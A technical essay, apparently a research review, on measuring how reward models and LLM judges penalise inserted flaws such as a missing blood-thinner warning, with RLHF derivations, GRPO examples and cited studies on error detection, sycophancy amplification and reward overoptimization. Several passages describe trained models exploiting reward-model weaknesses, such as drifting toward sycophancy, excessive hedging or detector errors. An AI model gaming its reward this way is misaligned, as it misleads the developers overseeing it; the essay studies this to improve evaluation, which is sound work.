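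The unfiltered list has the highest matched rate, but it flags almost every complete note because no real note records all 62 facts. The single prompt has the lowest matched rate, but it catches the most omissions at a tolerable false-alarm rate. It gave more than 90% of the complete notes exactly 10, so their scores have almost no spread and any lower score is evidence of an omission.

The pipeline loses much of its information if it averages its verdicts instead of acting on each one. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. Complete notes covered 95.3% of their facts, and incomplete ones covered 92.9%. At the same false-alarm rate on the held-out notes, a threshold on that average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the critical-fact rule caught 20.6%.

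Neither rule is ready to use unchanged. The team chose both after seeing some of the results, although each also worked on data not used to choose it. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline's false-alarm rate rose to 22.4% and the single prompt's to 44.2%, since real notes leave out many facts that the repaired ones include. Some of those alarms may be correct, because the notes counted as clean had only passed a panel's review. A new threshold lowered the single prompt's false-alarm rate to 5.2%, with 32.2% detection.

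### When pairing makes a judge look worse

Pairing can also lower an estimate. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested 15 openly available models on clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each flawed note differs from its clean version by an incorrect statement, usually a single sentence. The models were given one note at a time and labeled it as containing an error or not. Zhang and Beheshti then paired the answers and computed the both-correct rate, the share of pairs in which the model flagged the flawed note and cleared the clean one.

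A model that guesses at random on each note gets both right in 25% of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged below that across the four test sets. The highest average was 28.0%, from Qwen 3-32B. GPT-5 mini scored much higher, at 42.3%, but was tested on one English set only.

The both-correct rate (BCR) has a simple upper bound:

$$\text{BCR} \le \min(\text{sensitivity},\ \text{specificity})$$

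Sensitivity is the share of flawed notes that the model flags, and specificity is the share of clean notes that it clears. The both-correct rate counts a pair only if both verdicts are right, so it can't exceed either sensitivity or specificity. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94.2% of flawed notes but cleared only 7.2% of clean ones, so its both-correct rate could be at most about 7%, and the actual rate was 4.6%.

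F1, a common summary of detection performance, hides this problem. It combines the share of flawed notes caught with the share of flags that are correct. If half the notes are flawed, a model that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 and a both-correct rate of zero. On the largest English set, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%. In the Japanese set, 190 of the 295 notes are flawed, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.78, close to 0.80, the highest F1 in any of the 240 runs.

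A model can have a both-correct rate below 25% and still detect flaws better than chance. Random guessing gives 25% only if the two verdicts are independent, and a model reading two nearly identical notes tends to give the same verdict twice. The scorer in the worked example ranks the clean version higher in 98% of matched pairs. But even with the best single threshold, its both-correct rate is about 12%, because it separates a pair only when the threshold falls between the two scores.

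A fairer measure also counts the pairs that a model gets backwards, flagging the clean note and passing the flawed one. The both-correct rate minus the backwards rate equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Qwen 3-32B had a sensitivity of 69.4% and a specificity of 51.4%, so its both-correct rate was about 21 points higher than its backwards rate. By the same calculation, 14 of the 15 models flagged flawed notes more often than clean ones, although several did so by only a few points. Most of these models can distinguish flawed notes from clean ones slightly, but they have a strong tendency to give the same answer for every note.

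The sentences that the models cited as evidence support the same conclusion. In the largest English set, when a model flagged both the flawed note and its clean version, it cited the incorrect sentence in the flawed note about 70% of the time. It could often find the relevant sentence but couldn't tell the wrong version from the right one.

### The same flaws under two tests

The table lists studies that each tested one evaluator on the same material in two ways. Guessing would score 50% on every test, and ties count as half. For notes flagged alone, the figure is the average of the method's sensitivity and specificity, which is the accuracy it would have if half the notes were flawed.

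The gaps shouldn't be added together because they have different causes. Some come from showing the judge both versions, some from the match between two separate scores, and some from a style that favours the wrong answer. None of the known starting rates is close to the 98% in the worked example, so these evaluators' detection rates had less room to fall. No study here compared an answer containing an inserted flaw with both its clean copy and an independently written clean answer to the same prompt, which would measure the inflation most directly.

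| Study and material | First test | Second test | Gap in points | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, PERSEVALBENCH: misuse of a user's history | 89% side by side | 81% scored separately | 8 | Whether the judge saw both replies |
| Ebadian and colleagues: planted flaws in experiment designs | Side by side, varies by model | Scored separately, 68.8% at best | 4 to 19 | Whether the judge saw both designs |
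| Landesberg: whole responses, no inserted flaw | 80.6% side by side | 60.5% scored separately | 20 | Seeing both, and a prompt that discouraged ties |
| Doddapaneni and colleagues: flaws in long-form writing | 62% side by side | 71% scored separately | −9 | Whether the judge saw both answers |
| Liu and colleagues, RM-Bench: factual errors in chat, Skywork model | 80.0% in the same style | 69.5% over all nine style combinations | 10 | Whether style varied |
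| The same errors and model | 80.0% in the same style | 33.9% on hard comparisons | 46 | A style that favoured the wrong answer |
| Fox and colleagues: missing facts, best ordinary judge | 63.4% on matched pairs | 57.5% on unmatched notes | 6 | Whether the notes matched |
| Fox and colleagues: errors labelled by physicians, same judge | 82.7% on matched pairs | 81.1% on unmatched texts | 2 | Whether the texts matched |
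| Fox and colleagues: missing facts, pipeline | 79.5% on matched pairs | 60.9% on notes flagged alone | 19 | No clean version, and a rule in place of the average |
| Fox and colleagues: missing facts, single prompt with reasoning | 67.0% on matched pairs | 65.3% on notes flagged alone | 2 | No clean version, and a fixed threshold |

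## Can a small penalty for a flaw still shape a trained model?

A small penalty can shape a trained model because training applies it to a large number of responses. In an idealised calculation, a penalty of 0.3 within-prompt standard deviations cuts the share of flawed responses from 20% to about 6%. But if flawed responses also tend to have another feature that raises their scores, the flaw can become more common despite the penalty. A matched test would give the same detection rate in both cases.

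### How a small penalty adds up

The scorer in the worked example ranks a clean answer above an unrelated flawed one only 58% of the time, so a single comparison tells us almost nothing, but training uses far more than one. Suppose 20% of a model's answers omit the blood-thinner warning, the omission lowers the score by 0.3 points, and scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 1 point. Over 10,000 sampled answers, the flawed ones would average 0.3 points less than the clean ones, and the standard error of that difference would be 0.025. Reflection AI's training run used over 100 million samples, enough in principle to detect a much smaller penalty. The best argument for the matched test is that it can detect such small effects.

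How far the flaw rate falls depends on how hard the training pushes. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, training should find the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $r$ is the reward and β sets the price of drift. The KL divergence measures the drift in units called nats. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability. Now define a model $\pi^*$ by

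$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective equals $-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ plus a constant, so it is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Ideal training therefore multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

Let $p$ be the original share of flawed responses. Suppose the rest of the score, $s$, has the same distribution in flawed and clean responses, and the flaw always costs δ. After training, the total probability of flawed responses is proportional to $p\,e^{-\delta/\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{s/\beta}]$, and that of clean ones to $(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[e^{s/\beta}]$. Dividing one by the other removes the shared term:

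$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{-\delta/\beta}$$

The spread σ does not appear in this formula, but it affects how far the model drifts at a given β. If scores are normally distributed, multiplying by $e^{s/\beta}$ raises their average by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves their standard deviation unchanged. The resulting divergence is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. A developer who stops at a fixed divergence therefore has $1/\beta = \sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}/\sigma$, which gives

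$$\log\frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}} \approx -\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$$

(The formula leaves out the divergence from the change in the flaw rate itself, which is less than 0.1 nats in the worked example.) For a given amount of drift, the relative penalty δ/σ determines how much the flaw rate changes.

With δ/σ = 0.3 and a divergence of 10 nats, the log-odds fall by 0.3 × √20, or 1.34. That multiplies the odds by 0.26. A flaw rate of 20% means odds of 0.25, which fall to 0.065, or a rate of about 6%. The same starting rate changes as follows for other penalties and budgets:

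| Relative penalty δ/σ | 1 nat | 3 nats | 6 nats | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 16% | 15% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 11% | 8% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 6% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Ten nats is a lot of optimization. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) puts this at about 5.93 nats for the best of 1,024 responses, and reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 responses. At 10 nats, the average response would score about 4.5 standard deviations above the original average. Real scores may not follow a normal distribution that far out, so the figures for 1 and 3 nats are more reliable.

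### When the penalty is inconsistent

The calculation so far assumes that every flawed response loses the same amount. If the drop varies with standard deviation τ, training favours the flawed responses that lose least. For normally distributed drops that are unrelated to the rest of the score, the change in log-odds becomes

$$-\frac{\delta}{\beta} + \frac{\tau^2}{2\beta^2}$$

The second term works against the penalty and grows faster as β falls. With δ = 0.3, σ = 1 and the β that gave 10 nats before, a starting rate of 20% changes like this:

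| τ | Matched rate | Flaw rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 98% | 8% |
| 0.30 | 84% | 14% |
| 0.60 | 69% | 70% |

The unmatched rate is 58% in all three rows, so here the matched rate shows a difference that the unmatched rate misses. A matched rate of 98% means the flaw almost always lowers the score, which leaves few cases where training could reward it. A rate of 69% means the flaw raises the score in nearly a third of cases, and strong optimization can steer the model toward those cases.

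The 70% in the last row depends heavily on the extreme tail of the normal distribution, where a flaw adds a point or more to the score. At the β that gave 1 nat, the same variation would leave the flaw rate at 19%.

### Flaws that come with something the model rewards

The assumption that the flaw is independent of the rest of the score matters even more. Suppose the flaw lowers the score by 0.3σ, but responses with it score 0.5σ higher for other reasons, such as a warmer or more confident tone. Their net advantage is then 0.2σ. At 10 nats, this multiplies the odds of the flaw by about 2.4, raising its rate from 20% to about 38%.

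The matched test can't distinguish this case from the one in which the rate fell to 6%. The flawed copy keeps the tone of the original, so inserting the flaw still lowers the score by 0.3σ. An unmatched comparison has the same problem if the tester inserted the flaw, because the flawed answer still lacks the features that usually accompany such flaws. With naturally flawed answers, the clean answer would win only about 44% of the time.

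Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this mechanism without assuming independence. They study whether a model agrees with a user's false belief, but their result applies to any feature that a response either has or lacks. It implies that ideal training multiplies the odds of the feature by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{flawed}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{clean}]}$$

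with both averages taken over the original model's responses. Under weak optimization, the flaw becomes more common if flawed responses have the higher average reward. Under strong optimization, the highest scores dominate both averages, so a few flawed responses with very high scores can reverse the direction. The absolute change also depends on $p(1-p)$. If the original model almost never makes the error, or almost always does, training has few contrasting responses to work with.

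Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then sampled responses from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others. They had sorted the prompts using a different model's responses, so the score difference measured on one model's responses predicted the direction of change in another model. A version trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

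Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an extra penalty from the reward for agreeing responses, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. In the ibuprofen example, an extra penalty of 0.2σ would hold the flaw rate at 20%. But the developer would need a program that detects the missing warning in a single answer, and the best method for clinical notes caught only 37% of notes with an omission. Shapira and colleagues derived the remedy mathematically but did not test it, and they warn that training could teach the model to exploit a detector's errors.

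Best-of-n selection applies less pressure. If one of four candidates has a flaw that lowers its score by 0.3σ and the four are otherwise comparable, the flawed one wins about 18% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. If the flawed candidate also has an unrelated advantage of 0.5σ, it wins about 30% of the time.

### Why similar samples enlarge a small penalty

A penalty's effect also depends on how widely scores vary within a group of samples, because GRPO divides by that spread. In the earlier group of ibuprofen answers, scores varied widely, so a 0.2-point deduction for the missing warning lowered the answer's advantage only from 0.34 to 0.20.

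Now suppose the model has settled on one way of answering, and its samples score 2.12, 2.10, 2.08 and 1.90. The last one lacks the warning. The group's average is 2.05 and its standard deviation is about 0.10, so the flawed answer gets an advantage of −1.48. A deduction of about 0.2 points now produces a strong push against the flaw. If the four answers differed only in the missing warning, the flawed one would get an advantage of −1.5 whether the omission lowered its score by 2 points or 0.002.

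In that extreme case, the group is a matched test. Only the direction of the score difference matters, so the developer needs to know what share of flaws lower the score. The matched rate therefore becomes less misleading as the samples grow more alike.

This helps only if some of the answers have the flaw and others don't. When all four answers omit the warning, subtracting the group average removes the penalty. About 59% of groups of four contain both kinds of answer when the flaw rate is 20%, but only about 4% do when it is 1%. So the last few flawed answers are hard to train away, however consistent the penalty is.

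Dividing by a small standard deviation also enlarges differences that have nothing to do with quality. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the result an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, on groups of eight images per prompt. Reward models that scored each image separately gave similar images nearly equal scores. The size of the update is inversely proportional to the group's standard deviation, so tiny gaps between scores had large effects. Training with the reward model HPSv2 made the images oversaturated, and training with another, UnifiedReward, made them unnaturally dark while their scores kept rising.

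They replaced the scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons within each group. On a test of how well images match 600 prompts, the results were:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.3 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 |
| Pairwise win rates | 69.5 |

The win rates came from a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, so some of the improvement may come from a better judge. Small differences can also still have large effects with win rates. If the judge can put four images in a strict order, their win rates are always 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, however close the images are in quality. Random errors tend to cancel over many groups, but a consistent bias towards dark images would still accumulate. The method works only if the judge ranks images of similar quality more reliably than the separate scores do.

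### Small preferences that training should ignore

The argument that small effects accumulate applies equally to a reward model's irrelevant preferences. *Discretizing Reward Models* measured these in four widely used models, using questions with several equally good answers. The models scored a good answer above a bad one in 93% to 99% of pairs. But when both answers were equally good, their scores differed by no more than 10% of the range of scores for that prompt in only 35% to 45% of pairs. For a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, for example, one model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles.

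The researchers built such a preference into a reward model to see how it would affect a model trained on its rewards. Most of the reward model's training pairs contrasted a response that followed the instructions with one that didn't. In the remaining 10% or 20%, the responses were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". The researchers then used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with this reward model.

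With hedging in 20% of the pairs, the trained model followed instructions better at first, then got worse as it hedged more. In one example, it answered a riddle sensibly after 32 steps, but by step 112 it put "possibly" in nearly every sentence. With hedging in 10% of the pairs, performance also declined, although the hedging was not obviously excessive. A minor preference can therefore have a large effect on a trained model, which supports the first half of the case for the matched test. The other half is harder to defend, because a small penalty for a real flaw has to compete with preferences like this one.

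A developer can suppress small score differences, but doing so also removes some real penalties. *Discretizing Reward Models* scores each response several times with small random parts of the network switched off to roughly estimate how uncertain the score is. It then groups responses whose scores are probably close and gives each group a single reward. For Skywork V1, the model in the Wimbledon example, "close" meant within 10 points. If the blood-thinner warning were worth only 0.3 points on that scale, it would usually have no effect on the reward.

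Ignoring small differences did no clear harm in the team's main training runs. Grouped rewards did better than raw rewards by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and about as well in the other 14. All the runs started from the same language model, and the team measured mathematics and instruction-following, not rare omissions.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

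The link between a reward model's pairwise accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it depends strongly on which responses the test compares. A detection rate therefore doesn't necessarily measure what matters in training.

Kim and colleagues tried 16 test designs on 14 reward models for mathematics. For each reward model, they first measured overoptimization, meaning how far true accuracy departs from the reward model's scores as selection gets stronger. They did this by selecting from up to 1,024 responses per problem. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in overoptimization that a test's results could account for. The table shows five of the designs, using responses from MetaMATH-Mistral-7B for the selection:

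| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a GPT-4 model without preference training | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three style variants of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

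The first design resembles the mathematics part of RewardBench. It failed partly because the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could use length to tell them apart. Kim and colleagues therefore advise testers to minimise every difference between the responses except correctness. Ordinary variation still made the tests better. The best designs used solutions from many different models, while varying the style of one answer worked poorly because the variants were too much alike. The advice therefore makes more sense as a warning against systematic differences, such as wrong answers that are always longer, than as an argument for matched pairs. None of these designs used a flaw inserted into a copy of the correct answer.

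A design that predicted overoptimization well was not always the best at predicting training results. One design with an r² close to 0.9 for overoptimization had an r² of 0.74 for PPO training results, while another design exceeded 0.83 for those results. Findings also differed by subject. Liu and colleagues found that higher RM-Bench scores went with larger best-of-n gains in code and mathematics, but Kim and colleagues found a strong negative relationship between RM-Bench scores and best-of-n results in safety.

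Human votes provide a more direct check on the trained models. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues had nine reward models choose among 128,000 responses to 8,000 prompts. They used each reward model's choices to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, which learns directly from preferred and rejected responses. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons. The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original. Four of the nine ended slightly below the original, but within the margin of error.

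Pairwise accuracy predicted these ratings better than any other measure that used human preferences. Frick and colleagues got better predictions from each reward model's weaker categories than from its average, with a correlation that peaked at 0.80. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. A reward model that hardly penalised one type of flaw could have such a weakness despite a high average detection rate.

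In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick and colleagues chose not to make test pairs by altering a good answer, because such pairs don't represent the responses a reward model is given in training. Their accuracy figures are therefore evidence about unmatched comparisons. They also provide little evidence about gradual accumulation, because the language models were trained with DPO on one fixed set of responses instead of new samples at each step. The paper reports that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse performance in the language models trained using those reward models.

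In other experiments, large differences in reward model accuracy barely affected training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists six reward models based on versions of the Tulu 8B language model, with benchmark scores from 59.9 to 68.7. Language models trained with them using PPO scored between 59.5 and 60.4. Best-of-n results varied a little more, from 51.2 to 53.8. Reward models built on a different base model, or trained on different prompts, could do well on the benchmark and in best-of-n selection but do worse in PPO.

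Accuracy can be perfect and training still slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed to improve a model grows as the variance of its rewards shrinks. To test this, they treated one reward model, ArmoRM, as the true standard of quality. They then made a version that ranked every response correctly but squeezed the scores together, and compared it with five reward models trained on varying mixtures of data. The language model was Pythia-2.8B. Three of the seven rewards show the contrast:

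| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own responses | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 59% |
| True ranking with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed version improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. A measure that combined variance with accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and including the squeezed version lowers the ones for accuracy. Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

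More variance in the scores speeds up training as a whole, but it doesn't necessarily help to remove a particular flaw. If the variance comes from length or tone, it lowers the relative penalty for the flaw. The effect of variance also depends on the training method. Razin and colleagues mainly used RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the other samples but doesn't divide by their spread. GRPO does divide by the spread, so squeezing all the scores for a prompt by the same factor would leave the advantages unchanged. Best-of-n selection depends only on the ranking, so the squeezed version would choose perfectly.

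### Following one flaw into a trained model

These studies compare whole reward models, so they can't show how training changes the frequency of a single flaw with a known penalty. Testing that would require measuring the flaw's matched rate, its relative penalty, and how often it appears in the same language model's outputs before and after training.

Shapira and colleagues traced a single behaviour from the gap in reward to best-of-n selection and a PPO-trained model, but they measured the gap with separately generated answers instead of matched pairs. The hedging experiment also traced one preference into a trained model, but the researchers created that preference by choosing the reward model's training data, and it concerned a habit of style.

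The study that used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the reward included both a matched test and a trained model. But its edits, such as adding one to the final number, represented wrong answers in general. They don't show whether a specific omission, such as the missing blood-thinner warning, would become rarer at the rate predicted from its penalty.

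## How should sensitivity to a flaw be measured?

A tester should score the flawed and unflawed versions of each response separately, average the drop in score over these matched pairs, and divide it by the usual spread of scores among responses from the model to be trained. The tester should then check the flaw's effect in the setting where the reward model will be used, such as groups of sampled responses for GRPO. Matched pairs are still used because they measure the drop with the least effort.

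### Why matched pairs are worth keeping

A matched pair, scored alongside a harmless edit for comparison, shows whether the flaw itself lowers the score, which we can't tell from answers that just happen to omit the blood-thinner warning.

Pairs also need far fewer cases. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real penalty and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive in a two-sided test. The normal distribution turns those choices into the constants 0.84 and 1.96. An unpaired design scores flawed answers and separate clean answers to the same prompts, and the number it needs in each group is

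$$n_{\text{unpaired}} = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

A paired design depends on τ, the standard deviation of the drop, instead of the spread σ:

$$n_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\tau^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a penalty of 0.3σ, the unpaired design needs about 174 responses per group. With τ = 0.5σ, the paired design needs about 22 pairs, or 44 scores instead of 348. For a penalty of 0.1σ, the unpaired design needs about 1,570 responses per group and the paired design about 196 pairs. The unpaired design would need even more responses if the two groups used different prompts. In Landesberg's study, only 26% of the variance in GPT-5's scores lay within prompts. With that split, the unpaired design would need about 670 responses per group for a penalty of 0.3σ.

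A simulation in the textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?* shows why small unpaired samples fail. It compares groups with no true effect to groups with an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. With 10 or 20 people per group, the averages overlap considerably. They become more stable at about 80 per group, and at 320 they barely overlap.

Detecting a penalty takes less data than measuring it precisely. With 22 pairs and τ = 0.5σ, the 95% interval around a penalty of 0.3σ runs from about 0.09σ to 0.51σ, which excludes zero but is wide. With 200 pairs, it narrows to between 0.23σ and 0.37σ.

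Linguists face the same design choice when they ask people how acceptable a sentence sounds. A participant can pick the better of "Who do you think that she met?" and "Who do you wonder whether she met?", or rate each sentence alone. Sprouse and Almeida (2017), in *Design sensitivity and statistical power in acceptability judgment experiments*, used experiments and resampling to estimate how often four methods detect a real difference: forced choice, yes-no answers, ratings on a numbered scale, and magnitude estimation, in which people rate a sentence relative to a reference sentence. They covered 50 effect sizes from real linguistic phenomena and samples of 5 to 100 people.

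Marty, Chemla and Sprouse (2020), in *The effect of three basic task features*, ran six more experiments and found a clear advantage for showing related sentences together, whatever the response scale. In a tutorial on these methods, Hofmeister (2012) says that forced choice is the best way to find an effect because it "coerces participants to find a difference", but he thinks it is more useful to ask which method is most informative and predictive. Forced choice shows that one sentence is better, but not whether both are nearly fine or both are terrible, and a reward model's matched rate has the same limit.

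### The procedure

1. **Score each version alone.** Use the same prompt, template and scale as in training. If a generative judge's score changes from one call to the next, include that variation in σ, because training will face it too.

2. **Estimate δ from matched pairs.** Take clean responses from the model that training will change, usually called the policy. Insert the flaw into each and average the drops. Report τ and a confidence interval as well.

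3. **Estimate σ from fresh samples of the policy.** Sample several responses to each prompt, compute the variance for each prompt separately, average those variances and take the square root. Responses from other models may be more or less varied, and the policy's own spread can change during training, so repeat this step at later checkpoints.

4. **Report δ/σ.** Give the two numbers separately too, so that readers can see whether a low ratio comes from a small penalty or a wide spread.

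5. **Put the flawed copy into a group of sampled responses.** Let it replace its original, and record the change in rank and in the probability of selection. For GRPO, record the change in advantage. If the judge compares responses in pairs during training, have it compare the original and the flawed copy, in turn, with the same unrelated samples and report the change in win rate.

6. **Report flagging at a stated false-alarm rate.** Choose the threshold on one set of clean responses and test it on another. This is the yes-no task of signal detection theory, also called an A–Not A design. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, describe how it differs from forced choice.

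7. **Repeat the measurements with harmless edits of similar size.** Subtract their average drop from the flaw's, since a reward model may react to any edit.

The measurement requires only 800 scores, 400 for eight samples from each of 50 prompts and 400 for a flawed and a harmless copy of 200 of those samples. Pairs from the same prompt are not fully independent, so the confidence interval should treat the prompt as the unit.

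### The ibuprofen answers with invented scores

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the ibuprofen question, all with the blood-thinner warning. The tester makes one copy of each without the warning and another without the sentence about storing the tablets. All the scores in this table are invented:

| Answer | Original | No warning | No storage advice | Rank before and after losing the warning |
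|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 1, 1 |
| B | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2, 2 |
| C | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3, 5 |
| D | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 4, 5 |
| E | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 5, 5 |
| F | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 6, 6 |
| G | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7, 7 |
| H | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 8, 8 |

The matched rate is 100%, because all eight answers score lower without the warning. But six of them also score lower without the storage advice. Removing the warning lowers the score by 0.4 points on average, and removing the storage advice lowers it by 0.1, so the penalty is 0.3. Dividing that by the standard deviation of the original answers' scores, 0.99, gives a relative penalty of about 0.30.

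Deleting the warning from one answer at a time changes only two ranks. Best-of-8 selection picks A with or without its warning. One group isn't enough to estimate the probability of selection, but over many groups with normally distributed scores, a penalty of 0.3σ would lower a response's chance from 12.5% to about 8%.

Under GRPO, losing the warning would lower A's advantage from 1.57 to 1.25, so training would still strongly reinforce A. C's advantage would fall from 0.45 to −0.08. Of the four answers with above-average scores, training would still make A and B more likely without the warning, but it would make C and D less likely.

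A threshold of 0.3 flags one of the eight originals and one of the eight copies without the warning, so flagging does no better than chance here.

Eight answers are too few for a real report. The 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.43 for the penalty and from about 0.65 to 2.0 for σ, so the estimate of σ, the denominator, is less precise. With eight samples for each of 50 prompts, the standard error of σ would be about 4% of σ.

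### Edits that give the flawed copy away

An edit can leave traces that a natural answer wouldn't have. If the ibuprofen answer mentions "three things to check before you take it" and the tester deletes the warning, the edited copy lists only two. A judge could mark the copy down for the mismatch without knowing anything about blood thinners.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, tried to limit such side effects. They trained a language model to name behaviours that explain why a scalar reward model prefers one response to another. They tested each explanation by having an editing model add the behaviour to the lower-scored response and remove it from the higher-scored one. The explanation passed if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it.

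Before any edit, a language model checks that only the higher-scored response clearly shows the behaviour, and it quotes short phrases as evidence. The editing model then works around those phrases, with instructions not to correct other mistakes. On 50 response pairs, two language-model judges rated how cleanly the edits made the intended change, from 1 to 10:

| Editing method | Adding a behaviour | Removing a behaviour |
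|---|---|---|
| Guided by quoted phrases | 9.5–9.6 | 9.2–9.3 |
| Direct request | 9.4 | 8.0–8.4 |
| Random edit | 3.2–3.3 | 1.8–4.2 |

The guidance helped most with removal, which is how a tester creates an omission. One of the two judges, GPT-5-mini, had also written the edits, so its ratings are weaker evidence. The audit rates the edits but doesn't compare how far each kind of edit moved the reward, so it can't replace a baseline of harmless edits.

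Even guided edits can change more than the behaviour being tested. In one example, the behaviour is inviting the user to say which type of wave they mean. The lower-scored answer ended with an odd question about water waves on the moon. The editing model replaced that question with the invitation, and the score rose by 2.47 points. Removing a similar invitation from the higher-scored answer lowered its score by only 0.31 points. Much of the larger change may have come from removing the moon question.

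Another example asked how many legs a MacBook has. Adding a clarification to the lower-scored answer, which said four, raised its score by 5.56 points, perhaps because the edit also corrected the mistake. Removing the clarification from the better answer lowered its score by 0.33. The explanation passed in both directions, so the pass rate doesn't show that one effect was 17 times the other. A tester should report the size of the change in each direction separately.

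The trained model's explanations passed both tests 38% to 48% of the time, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o's. More than half failed at least one test, so a tester can't assume that a quality raises a reward model's score just because high-scoring responses have it.

He and colleagues also made new training data by inserting superficial features into rejected responses. GPT-4o then checked that the feature appeared only in the edited response and that the other response was still better. For one reward model, they tried six features on 500 pairs each, and only 775 edited pairs passed the checks and a length filter.

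### Checking that only the intended quality differs

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a broader set of checks on 2,830 pairs of answers to personal questions. For each pair, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to meet the user's particular criteria and another to avoid them. It wrote both from scratch, so the pairs are not matched, but the checks would also work on matched pairs.

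Human annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5. The answers that avoided the criteria scored about 3.4 points lower on meeting the user's needs, which was the intended difference. They also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. These smaller gaps are consistent enough that a reward model could exploit them, although Ma and colleagues describe the two sets as equal in general quality.

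Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell the two kinds of answer apart by style. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". Another used features such as answer length, sentence length and punctuation. The classifiers were 61% to 65% accurate, which Ma and colleagues take as evidence that style alone can't reliably separate the answers. But guessing would give about 50%, so some stylistic signal remains. On arts and entertainment questions, the function-word classifier reached 65%, and four of the six scalar reward models scored lower. This doesn't show that the reward models relied on style, because the classifier had trained on similar pairs and they hadn't.

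Ma and colleagues then had another model paraphrase every answer. The six reward models' accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points, so their preferences didn't depend much on exact wording. But a paraphrase can keep an answer's length and organisation, which could still influence the score.

The most informative check compares the judge's accuracy with and without the information that defines the user's preference. In the main test, the reward models saw neither the user's history nor the criteria, yet Gemini-3-Flash picked the intended answer 72% to 76% of the time. When it saw both, it was right 98% to 99% of the time. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance results without this information to overlap between personal wishes and generally good advice. The difference in general quality between the answers may also have helped. An accuracy of 76% is therefore weak evidence of sensitivity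 to a personal preference that the judge has never seen.

### Inserted flaws and natural ones

A clean edit can still create a flaw that the policy would never produce. If a tester deletes the blood-thinner warning from a thorough answer, the result is a thorough answer with one gap, but the policy may omit the warning mainly from short answers or from answers that assume the user is healthy.

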